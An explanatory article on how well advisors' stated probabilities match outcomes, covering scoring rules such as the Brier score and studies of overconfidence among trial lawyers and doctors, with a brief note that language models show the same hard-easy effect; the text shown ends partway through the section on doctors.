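# Calibration of AI Advice Compared with Lawyers, Doctors and Professional Forecasters

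## What does it mean for an advisor to be well calibrated?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the predicted things happen. A lawyer who tells a hundred clients that each has an 80% chance of winning is well calibrated if about eighty of them win. The idea applies to any advice given with a degree of certainty, such as a doctor's estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of living five years, an economist's forecast of a 25% chance of recession, or an AI system's answer to a legal question with a stated confidence of 90%.

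Clients base decisions on their advisors' probability estimates. Suppose a client must choose between a $50,000 settlement and a trial that would bring $100,000 or nothing. Leaving aside costs and risk aversion, she should settle if her chance of winning is 40% and go to trial if it is 70%. If her lawyer says 70% in the kind of case that clients win 40% of the time, she will reason correctly from that estimate and go to trial when she should settle.

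Meteorologists developed most of the measures of calibration, because weather forecasters can state a probability every day and learn the result soon after. Psychologists adopted them to study how well people judge their own knowledge, and researchers now apply them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

Nobody can check calibration on a single case. A client who hears 80% and then loses has no proof that the lawyer erred, because one client in five should lose at that figure. The check needs many forecasts, grouped by the probability stated. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives an invented record of 64 forecasts that shows what such a grouping looks like:

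| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

A plot of the last column against the first is a calibration curve, which is a straight diagonal line for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. This forecaster's curve is close to the diagonal in the middle but departs from it at the ends, where two events the forecaster called impossible happened and one called certain did not.

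An advisor can be well calibrated without distinguishing between strong and weak cases. Suppose that 60% of plaintiffs in some type of case win. That figure is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a whole class of similar cases. A lawyer who says "60%" to every such plaintiff, without opening their files, will be well calibrated, even though a plaintiff with a signed confession from the other side gets the same number as a plaintiff with no evidence. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call this kind of forecaster the "base rate judge".

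He lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Discrimination can also exist without calibration. A lawyer might say 90% to clients who go on to win 70% of the time and 60% to clients who win 30% of the time. Her numbers are too high, but they separate the strong cases from the weak ones, and anyone who knows her record can adjust them. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that a statistical correction can always repair calibration after the fact but cannot supply discrimination that the forecasts lacked. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, accordingly say that forecasters should aim to be as specific as they can while staying calibrated.

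An advisor is overconfident when average stated confidence exceeds the share of judgements that prove right. For example, an advisor who is 85% confident on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Confidence here means confidence in the answer the advisor favours. Someone who gives an event a 0% chance is 100% confident that it will not happen, so the top and bottom rows of the table above both show overconfidence.

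### Confidence in a fact and the chance of an outcome

"Ninety per cent" can express uncertainty about an existing fact or about a future event. A doctor who is 90% sure that a patient has pneumonia is uncertain about a fact that a good enough test would settle today. A lawyer who gives a client a 90% chance of winning is forecasting an outcome that depends on a judge, an opponent and witnesses whom nobody can fully predict. Better knowledge moves the doctor's confidence towards 0% or 100%, but even the best-informed lawyer may still have to say 60%.

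Researchers measure calibration about facts and calibration about outcomes differently. In the classic psychological experiment on facts, people answer a question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then state how sure they are on a scale from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because anyone less sure than that would switch to the other answer. Forecasts of outcomes need the full scale from 0% to 100%, since a lawyer may sensibly take on a case with a 20% chance of winning. Good calibration on exam questions therefore doesn't show how well the same person or AI system would judge a trial or an illness.

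Advice often mixes the advisor's confidence in a judgment with the probability of an outcome, and this can cause errors. Say a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis, that 80% of patients with that disease recover, and that only 30% would recover if the diagnosis is wrong. The patient's chance of recovery is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%, or 75%. A doctor who quotes 80% has left out the chance that the diagnosis is wrong.

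### Two ways to score a record

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the standard score for probability forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that the scoring systems of his day tempted forecasters into "hedging", that is, into forecasting something other than what they expected because it would score better. For events that either happen or do not, the modern form of his score is:

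Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and Σ is an instruction to add up the squared gaps over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, a record of certainties that all prove false scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version counts the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately, so its values are twice as large.)

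If six of ten forecasts made at 80% come true, each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the four failures adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.24 + 2.56 = 2.80, and the average is 0.28.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that any such score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

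Miscalibration is the squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events that happened when the forecaster stated it, averaged over all forecasts. Here that is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Discrimination is the squared gap between those shares and the base rate, averaged in the same way. It is zero here because the forecaster always states the same probability, so the only share is the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and no forecaster can change it. The score of 0.28 is therefore 0.04 for miscalibration plus 0.24 for uncertainty.

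It helps to set two other forecasters beside this one, facing the same ten events:

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five events (four happen), 40% for the other five (two happen) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The constant 60% forecast is calibrated in this set and beats the constant 80% forecast, but it is the same for every case. Only the last forecaster can help a client who wants to know about her own case.

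The score rewards honesty because an advisor minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q and says p, the penalty she expects is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which averages to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. For example, a lawyer who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if he says 60%, 0.28 if he says 80% and 0.40 if he claims certainty. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews these scores.

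Squaring the gap between p and y matters because it removes an incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were the plain gap, the same lawyer would expect a penalty of 0.48 for being honest and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Kolassa warns against the unsquared penalty for this reason. Even a proper score encourages honesty only in people whose reward depends on it. A lawyer who earns his living by signing up clients may earn more by saying 80% than 60%, even if this worsens his Brier score.

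Researchers who study AI systems more often report the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

Expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

Here n is the number of answers in a band, and N is the total number of answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), for example, used ten equal bands and an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. The ten forecasts at 80% fall into a single band, so their error is |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.20.

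Expected calibration error is easy to read but has two weaknesses. It drops the sign of each gap, so underconfident and overconfident advisors can get the same figure, and Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately for that reason. It also ignores discrimination, which is how well an advisor separates likelier events from less likely ones. The forecaster who always said 60% and the one who sorted the ten events into likelier and less likely both have an error of zero. Anyone can reach zero by quoting the right base rate to everybody, so the measure is a poor way to judge an advisor on its own.

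### Why hard questions make people look overconfident

The most consistent finding in this field is the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On two-option general-knowledge questions, people shift from overconfidence to underconfidence at the difficulty where they get about 75% right. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven language models, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

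Random error in an advisor's confidence can make her overconfident on hard questions even if she is neither vain nor trying to sell anything. Suppose she is right 55% of the time on hard questions and 95% of the time on easy ones. She can only partly tell them apart, so her confidence averages 65% on the hard questions and 85% on the easy ones. She is therefore ten points overconfident on the hard questions and ten points underconfident on the easy ones. Over an equal mix, she is right 75% of the time and 75% confident on average. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) develops this argument to explain why some studies found people underconfident and others found them overconfident.

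Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, added two more mechanical causes of the hard-easy effect. The first is that the confidence scale has limits. Someone who should say 100% can err only downwards, and someone who should say 50% on a scale that starts there can err only upwards, so random errors pull confidence towards the middle. The second is that overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so a lucky score lowers it and an unlucky score raises it. Suppose four people each have a true accuracy of 75% and each say 75%. If two score 80% by good luck and two score 70% by bad luck, the first two look underconfident and the others overconfident, though all four judged themselves perfectly. When Juslin and colleagues corrected data from their own laboratory for both causes, the slope of the hard-easy effect shrank from −0.63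 to −0.20.

They also reviewed 130 data sets and found that overconfidence depended heavily on how the questions were chosen. When researchers picked the questions themselves, people were 73% confident and 64% correct. When researchers drew questions at random from a defined set, such as all the world's countries, people were again 73% confident, but 72% correct. Hand-picked questions include more trick items, which accounted for much of the well-known overconfidence.

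The statistical account does not explain all overconfidence. Harvey (1997) objected that some remains even when questions are better selected, and that those who explain it by random error use the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. Even in Juslin and colleagues' data, people were overconfident by about five points on hard sets of randomly drawn questions. A client who is told 65% when the chance is 55% is also misled whatever the cause. But the statistical account does show that we can't judge advisors' character from their overconfidence scores alone. A profession that handles harder cases than another will tend to look more overconfident, so a fair comparison has to show accuracy as well.

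### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a lawyer expects to win seven cases in ten and wins five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, as when she wrongly thinks she wins more than her colleagues do. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, and it usually shows up as ranges that are too narrow. The lawyer is overprecise if her ranges for damages are meant to contain the true award nine times in ten but contain it only five times.

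Moore and Healy measured all three at once. They gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each and asked them to assign a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10. Part of the students' pay depended on a scoring rule related to the Brier score, so honest estimates earned the most. On hard quizzes the students scored 0.71 on average but, before seeing the answers, believed they had scored 1.50. On easy ones they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. Their errors went in the opposite direction when they compared themselves with a randomly chosen earlier participant, placing themselves 0.48 points too high on easy quizzes and 1.36 points too low on hard ones.

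Moore and Healy again attribute this to noise, but add that people who are unsure how they did lean towards what they expected beforehand. They lean further when guessing about others, because they know less about how others did. After a very hard quiz, a student therefore overestimates his own score and guesses that everyone else scored even higher. The students got full results after every quiz, but did not get steadily better at estimating their own scores.

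Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges that the students were about 90% confident in contained the true score 73% of the time, and Moore and Healy admit that their theory does little to explain why. For advisors, this may be the most serious of the three forms of overconfidence, because it is the hardest to explain away as noise.

Most studies of overestimation ask questions such as "how sure are you that this answer is right?" These questions cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of one answer is both. To distinguish them, a researcher must also ask for something such as an expected number of correct answers or a range.

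### What a usable record contains

Judging an advisor by any of these measures requires a record that states a probability for every case. "You have a good chance" is too vague to score, because no outcome can contradict it. The record must also date each forecast, because a verdict is easier to predict the day before than a year before.

The advisor must define the outcome beforehand. "Winning" is vague when a plaintiff asks for a million dollars and receives fifty thousand, and an advisor who decides afterwards what counted as a win will nearly always judge the prediction correct. Somebody must then find out what happened, which is difficult. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) could follow up only 481 of the 859 lawyers who had named a minimum goal in advance.

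Missing cases do the most harm when they are missing for a reason. If the advisor in the earlier example, who made ten forecasts at 80%, forgets two of the four failures, the record shows six successes in eight, or 75%. The Brier score falls from 0.28 to 0.19, and a badly overconfident record looks almost perfectly calibrated. Merkle and Hartman note that their methods cannot directly handle forecasters who choose which questions to answer or when. An honest record therefore lists every forecast, including those still waiting for a result.

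The advisor's track record also has to be long enough. A perfectly calibrated advisor who says 80% ten times will, by bad luck, see six or fewer successes about 12% of the time, so six successes in ten is only weak evidence of poor calibration. If the advisor says 80% a hundred times and sees only sixty successes, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

Gneiting and Raftery stress that even with complete records, two advisors can be compared directly only if both faced the same cases. If 95% of cases end the same way, an advisor with no skill can get a Brier score of about 0.05 (lower is better) by quoting the base rate, while an advisor with real insight may do no better than 0.20 on cases that split evenly.

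## How well do lawyers predict the outcomes of their own cases?

Trial lawyers are overconfident by about seven percentage points on average, and by much more when they feel nearly sure of success. The main evidence comes from Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, who asked American lawyers to forecast the outcome of a live case and later compared the forecasts with the results.

### What 481 lawyers predicted

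The researchers recruited lawyers from 44 states, partly at training seminars and partly by telephone, and asked each to pick a case expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. The lawyer gave the case a code name to protect the client and stated a minimum goal, the least that would count as a win. The lawyer then estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, of achieving "this outcome or something better". After the case ended, the researchers telephoned to ask about the outcome and compared it with the original goal.

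The lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of success on average, and 57% of them succeeded. If they had been well calibrated, a gap that large would have occurred by luck in only about one in a thousand such studies.

The average doesn't show that lawyers erred in both directions. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who estimated between 46% and 65% were about right. Above that, lawyers were overconfident, and generally more so the higher their estimates. Civil lawyers with confidence above 75% gave an average estimate of 81% but reached their goals 63% of the time. Among all lawyers who estimated 86% or more, 70% succeeded, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

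Discrimination was also weak. From the least confident group to the most confident, stated confidence rose by about 60 points or more, while success rose by 22. Quoting 57% to every client would have done better at both ends of the scale. If we treat everyone in a group as having stated the group's average, the least confident lawyers get a Brier score of 0.29, against 0.26 for saying 57% every time. The confident civil lawyers get 0.27, against 0.24. Nobody knew the 57% in advance, but a firm that kept records of its own cases could know a similar figure.

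### What the error costs a client

The 18 points between 81% and 63% are enough to turn good advice into bad. Suppose a defendant offers $60,000 to settle a $100,000 claim. At trial the plaintiff will win everything or nothing, and she will pay $10,000 in costs either way. If p is her chance of winning, a trial is worth on average:

p × $100,000 − $10,000

A trial is worth more to the plaintiff than the $60,000 offer only if her chance of winning is above 70%. At 81%, a trial is worth $71,000 on average, so she should refuse the offer. At 63%, it is worth $53,000, so she should accept. If she goes to trial believing her chance is 81% when it is really 63%, she will be $7,000 worse off on average than if she had settled. She will also run a 37% risk of winning nothing and owing $10,000.

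The same error is harmless when the offer is far from the borderline. She needs only a 50% chance of winning to prefer trial to a $40,000 offer, and an 85% chance to prefer it to a $75,000 offer, so the two forecasts lead to the same decision in each case.

### Which lawyers were overconfident

The results differed by side:

| Side | Lawyers | Average confidence | Reached the goal | Later said they had reached it |
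|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defence | 155 | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defence | 65 | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 481 | 64% | 57% | 66% |

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were overconfident by more than 13 points and account for about two-thirds of the whole study's excess. The gaps for the other three groups are small enough to be luck, given how few lawyers each contains. (The two civil success rates can add up to more than 100% because a settlement may satisfy both sides' minimum goals.)

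Lawyers with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Those with up to ten years' experience were 65% confident and succeeded 57% of the time, while those with more than ten were 63% confident and succeeded 55% of the time. The researchers did not ask how many similar cases each lawyer had handled, and senior lawyers may take on harder ones, so experience may still help in ways this comparison misses. But these results give clients no reason to trust a senior lawyer's estimate more than a junior's.

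Men and women were about equally confident, at 64% and 65%, but women reached their goals 64% of the time and men 55%. The sample included only 99 women, so this difference could be due to chance, though summaries of the study present it as more certain. Women who put their chances at 66% to 75% were well calibrated, while men in that range were overconfident. Above 75%, both were overconfident.

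The last column of the table may help explain why experience improves calibration so little. When the researchers called back, they did not remind lawyers of their original goals, and some lawyers claimed to have met goals they had missed. Two-thirds of the 208 lawyers who fell short were somewhat or very pleased with the result. A lawyer who was 64% confident and remembers succeeding 66% of the time will see nothing to correct. Feedback can improve forecasts, as it has in other professions, but only if forecasters compare the outcome with what they wrote down.

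### How far to trust these figures

The researchers could not follow up 378 lawyers, mostly because their trials were postponed until after the study ended, which probably has little to do with who was going to win. If these lawyers were as confident as the rest, they would have needed to succeed in about 74% of their cases to close the gap, which is possible but unlikely.

Only 31% of the cases in the study went to trial, while 59% settled and the rest ended in dismissal or some other legal step, so the study doesn't directly measure how well lawyers predict judges and juries. A lawyer can therefore miss her goal by giving good advice. If her best witness proves unreliable, settling for less than the original minimum may be the client's wisest choice, but the study counts it as a failure. However, including settled cases avoids the distortion of looking only at trials.

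Each lawyer also chose their own goal. One may have chosen a sum they were almost certain to get and another a sum close to an opening demand, so the success rates can't be used to rank lawyers by skill. Calibration is less affected, since a lawyer with an ambitious goal can state a low probability. Because each lawyer supplied only one case, we can't tell whether most lawyers are slightly overconfident or a minority are very overconfident.

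Random error in stated confidence, which helps to cause the hard-easy effect, also explains part of this pattern, because it makes high estimates too high and low estimates too low. But random error that raises estimates as often as it lowers them doesn't change the average, and the lawyers' average was still too high. The limits of the scale can't explain that high average either, since they would pull it down towards 50%. Civil lawyers as a whole were overconfident by about 8 points, and the most confident of them by 18, so random error might account for the other 10.

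Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues summarize two earlier studies with the same main finding. In 1988 Elizabeth Loftus and Willem Wagenaar found that criminal defence lawyers they met at training seminars were overconfident, as were civil defence lawyers. In 1990 Marijke Malsch studied Dutch criminal lawyers, who work in a less adversarial system, and found that the more confident ones won somewhat more often. Specialists in her sample were better calibrated than general practitioners, and women were better calibrated than men. Years in practice again made no difference.

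### Settlement offers that clients refused

A larger body of data covers settlement offers that one side rejected before trial. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined 2,054 California civil cases that were decided by a judge, jury or arbitrator after settlement talks failed. It counted a rejection as an error if the result was no better for the rejecting side than the other side's last offer. Plaintiffs made this error in 61% of cases and defendants in 24%. Earlier studies had found similar rates in California, and Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) gives later figures of about 60% and 27%.

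Such numbers are weak evidence of lawyers' calibration, though writers often cite them alongside the evidence on it, as *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) does. For example, a plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $100,000 is right to refuse a $25,000 offer, because a trial is worth $40,000 to her on average, leaving costs aside. But she still has a 60% chance of losing and regretting the refusal.

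The sums involved even suggest that plaintiffs gained on average by rejecting settlement offers. When plaintiffs erred they lost $43,100 on average, but when defendants erred they lost $1.14 million. The averages that Kiser and colleagues report imply that, across all the cases, plaintiffs were awarded about $536,000 each and had turned down about $112,000. A minority of huge awards produced that difference, and the figures exclude most legal costs. Still, if either side misjudged its prospects on average, it was the defendants. The data are also consistent with defendants judging the odds correctly and gambling anyway, since people facing a certain loss often prefer to take a risk.

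Tried cases are also an unusual sample, because most disputes settle. Suppose a trial over the $100,000 claim described earlier would cost each side $10,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 75%, she will want at least $65,000 to settle. If the defendant's lawyer puts that chance at 50%, he will pay at most $60,000, and they will go to court. With these costs, the two sides have room for a deal unless they disagree by more than 20 points. Lawyers with realistic estimates therefore tend to settle, so trials over-represent lawyers who misjudged. For this reason, Kiser and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to settled cases.

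George Priest and Benjamin Klein's theory predicts that cases that go to trial will be close, with plaintiffs winning about half of them and both sides making mistakes equally often. The Californian plaintiffs instead won 63% of contract cases but only 20% of medical malpractice cases, and 81% of the malpractice plaintiffs would have done at least as well by accepting the last offer. The type of case and the kind of tribunal mattered much more than the lawyers' experience, law school or size of firm.

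### Assigning sides at random

A lawyer may overrate her client's case because representing him has skewed her judgment. She may also have taken him on because she already thought he was right. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, point out that lawyers often choose their field, their side within it, their firm and their clients. These choices can produce overconfidence even without loyalty to the client. If a lawyer considers fifty cases and takes the ten that seem strongest, she will tend to pick ones she has overrated, much as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the value of what he is buying.

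Random assignment removes this problem. Researchers give everyone the same case file and randomly assign each person to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. If the role has no effect, two large groups should make the same forecast on average. Any systematic difference must come from the role, and researchers can detect it without knowing the right answer. The method does not show how the error divides between the sides. Spamann (2020) notes in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that it could all come from one side.

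Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) ran an early experiment with 80 undergraduates and 80 law students in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*. Everyone read about the same motorcycle accident, for which the injured rider was claiming $100,000, and guessed what a judge had awarded. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) recount the results in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. Students playing the plaintiff guessed $14,527 more than students playing the defendant, a difference of almost half the actual award of $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments that favoured it. The further apart a pair's guesses were, the longer they took to negotiate and the more often they failed to agree.

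Spamann had 391 students at two leading American law schools act out an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as the judge. The students then predicted how the Supreme Court would rule. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Most of the students had received their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Men and women showed about the same bias.

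The bias towards one's own side persisted with longer involvement. Eigen and Listokin surveyed students after moot court competitions, for which the typical student had prepared for over 30 hours. These students too overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had been given.

*Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?*, which reports an experiment with 215 law students, offers a rival explanation for some of lawyers' errors. It argues that lawyers often give widely scattered estimates because they don't know exactly what legal standard a judge will apply, so they rely on their own view of the case. This fits the noise in the 481 lawyers' forecasts, but it can't explain why two randomly chosen groups lean in opposite directions.

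### Does listing the weaknesses help?

In laboratory studies, the most promising remedy is to have people write down the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this on 98 business students, using the same motorcycle accident case for all of them. Without the exercise, plaintiffs predicted an award about $21,800 higher than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. The exercise reduced the gap to about $4,700 and the failure rate to 4%. When Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 law students acting as counsel, it reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their opinions about what settlement would be fair.

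Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 212 of their 481 practising lawyers to give reasons why they might fail before stating a probability of success. Their estimates averaged 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers', and they were just as overconfident when their confidence was high. The exercise seemed to help only lawyers with low confidence, who were less prone to underrate their chances. Eighteen lawyers would not give any reasons. Of the first reasons the rest gave, only 3% concerned their own or their opponents' skill or preparation.

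The researchers suggest that people resist such exercises more when they have a real stake in the case. A lawyer months into a case may also have already thought of its weaknesses, and so learn nothing new from writing them down. The experiments also measured the gap between the two sides' predictions rather than the accuracy of either. A smaller gap is enough to help the sides settle, but both could still be wrong about what the judge will decide.

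Telling people to be neutral seems to help less. Before some of the students made their predictions, Spamann reminded them that they were no longer advocates. The gap between the two sides' predictions was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Reasons to sound sure

Lawyers may also gain from appearing confident. Loftus and Wagenaar wrote that "lawyers need to feel and display overconfidence in order to attract clients", and then to keep them. The 481 lawyers gave their estimates to researchers, and nobody recorded what they told their clients, which may have been more optimistic. Some lawyers may have been more pessimistic with clients, since Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that those who have dealt with several disappointed clients may deliberately lower all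 their clients' expectations.

Kiser and colleagues cite an unpublished 1998 manuscript by three of the same researchers, which suggests that lawyers on contingency fees forecast less carefully than others, even though they are paid only if they win. These lawyers were as confident as the rest but won 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall. This is consistent with the large gap among plaintiffs' lawyers, who often work for contingency fees.

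Commercial pressure can't be the whole cause, because students with no clients to win show the same partisan bias. Some overconfidence is present before legal training begins. *Optimistic Overconfidence* reports a survey of 629 new law students, who expected on average to finish ahead of 75% of their class. Their predictions had almost no relation to the grades they later earned.

In Eigen and Listokin's study, writing instructors gave lower marks for advocacy to the more overconfident moot court students. This does not prove that overconfidence does harm, since weaker students may just be worse at both arguing and judging cases, nor does it support the idea that lawyers have to overestimate their chances of winning in order to argue well.

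## How well do doctors judge diagnoses and survival, and what do they tell patients?

Doctors' confidence in a diagnosis only weakly predicts whether it is right, and it hardly falls when cases get harder. Doctors greatly overestimate how long people entering hospices will live. However, their estimates are nearly right on average when researchers ask for the probability of surviving to a certain date instead of a length of time. Many hospice doctors would tell a patient a longer time than they privately expect, which adds to the error.

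### Confidence in a diagnosis

When 118 American general internists (doctors who treat a wide range of illnesses in adults) diagnosed four written cases, they got 55% of the easier ones right and 6% of the harder ones. Their confidence fell much less, from an average of 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones. If we read those ratings as percentages, the internists were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones, though this conversion is rough because a rating out of ten is not a stated probability. The more confident doctors asked for fewer of the extra tests that might have exposed their mistakes.

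The study used only two cases at each level of difficulty, so the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. A case that 94% of doctors misdiagnose may strongly suggest the wrong disease, like the trick questions that inflate overconfidence in general-knowledge experiments.

Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, used 36 difficult cases and got a different result. They gave nine cases each to 72 medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 experienced internists on medical school faculties. To measure confidence, they asked how likely each person would be to seek help with the case. The faculty doctors were right in 50% of cases, according to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), and their confidence matched their correctness in 64%. The published figures imply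 roughly this breakdown of the faculty's cases:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 27% | 13% |
| Not confident | 23% | 37% |

The faculty were confident in 40% of cases and right in 50%, so they were underconfident if anything. They were right about two-thirds of the time when they felt confident and 38% of the time when they did not, so their confidence was a useful but unreliable sign that they were right. The students' confidence matched their correctness more often, in 78% of cases, because they recognized that the cases were too hard for them.

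These doctors may have looked so modest because of how Friedman and colleagues measured confidence. A careful doctor who is 70% sure may still want a colleague's opinion, and they would count her as lacking confidence. They also counted a diagnosis as right if it appeared anywhere on the doctor's list of possibilities.

In *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems and use more realistic cases. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients with headaches and asked 52 French doctors whether each patient needed urgent investigation. Half the descriptions contained at least one official warning sign, such as a sudden onset or a fever. After each decision, the doctors marked their confidence on a line from a random guess (50%) to certainty (100%).

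The doctors were right 79% of the time but 88% confident on average, and 46 of the 52 were overconfident. The typical doctor was only about four percentage points more confident when right than when wrong. Cases with a single warning sign were much harder than cases with none or with several, but the doctors were no less confident about them. When they wrongly decided that an urgent case could wait, they were still 84% confident on average. Neither seniority nor specialty made a clear difference to their confidence.

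At the end, the researchers asked the doctors what share of the 60 cases they had got right. On average, the doctors guessed about ten percentage points too low, although they had been overconfident about single cases. An advisor's calibration can depend on which question someone asks, including when the advisor is estimating survival.

The wider literature is also mixed. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which measured calibration. Confidence often failed to match accuracy, but some groups were overconfident and others underconfident. For example, *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* reports that anaesthesiology residents answered 81% of questions correctly but felt confident about only 64% of their answers. Those questions mostly tested knowledge of rules and procedures,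 so the result is only weak evidence about diagnosing patients.

Experience did not reliably improve calibration in the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, although experienced doctors seemed better at recognizing complex cases and lowering their confidence. Doctors may be overconfident partly because they feel surer as they learn more about a patient, even if the new information doesn't help. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a classic experiment in which Oskamp gave clinicians information about a single patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

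Aiyer and colleagues report that asking doctors to consider specific alternative diagnoses has improved accuracy and calibration, but simply telling them to reflect has not. Feedback during training has also helped.

### Probabilities before and after a test

Doctors also have to estimate how likely a disease is before ordering a test, and then revise that estimate when the result arrives. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) examined both steps in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They asked 553 American primary care practitioners about four common situations. Of these practitioners, 89% were doctors and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. An expert panel worked out the correct probabilities from published research.

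In the table, the practitioners' median estimate comes first and the range supported by evidence follows in brackets:

| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
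| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every estimate in the table is too high. To see where the errors arose, it helps to separate the starting estimate from the weight that practitioners gave to the test. The correct way to combine them uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

Odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

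The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive mammogram, it is between 13 and 33. Someone who starts with a 5% probability of disease and applies that ratio correctly will end between 41% and 63%. The median answer of 50% was therefore reasonably consistent with the starting estimate of 5%, but that estimate was about 20 times too high.

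The practitioners also gave too much weight to the heart patient's exercise stress test. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 2.7, which should raise a starting estimate of 10% to about 20%, but the median answer was 70%. They gave too little weight to negative mammograms, which should cut the odds of breast cancer by at least three-quarters. The typical practitioner left the estimate unchanged.

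One question gave the practitioners every number they needed to work out how likely someone with a positive test result was to have a disease. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, one will have a true positive and about 50 will have false positives, so the correct answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The practitioners' median answer was 95%. People who give that answer ignore the base rate of 1 in 1,000.

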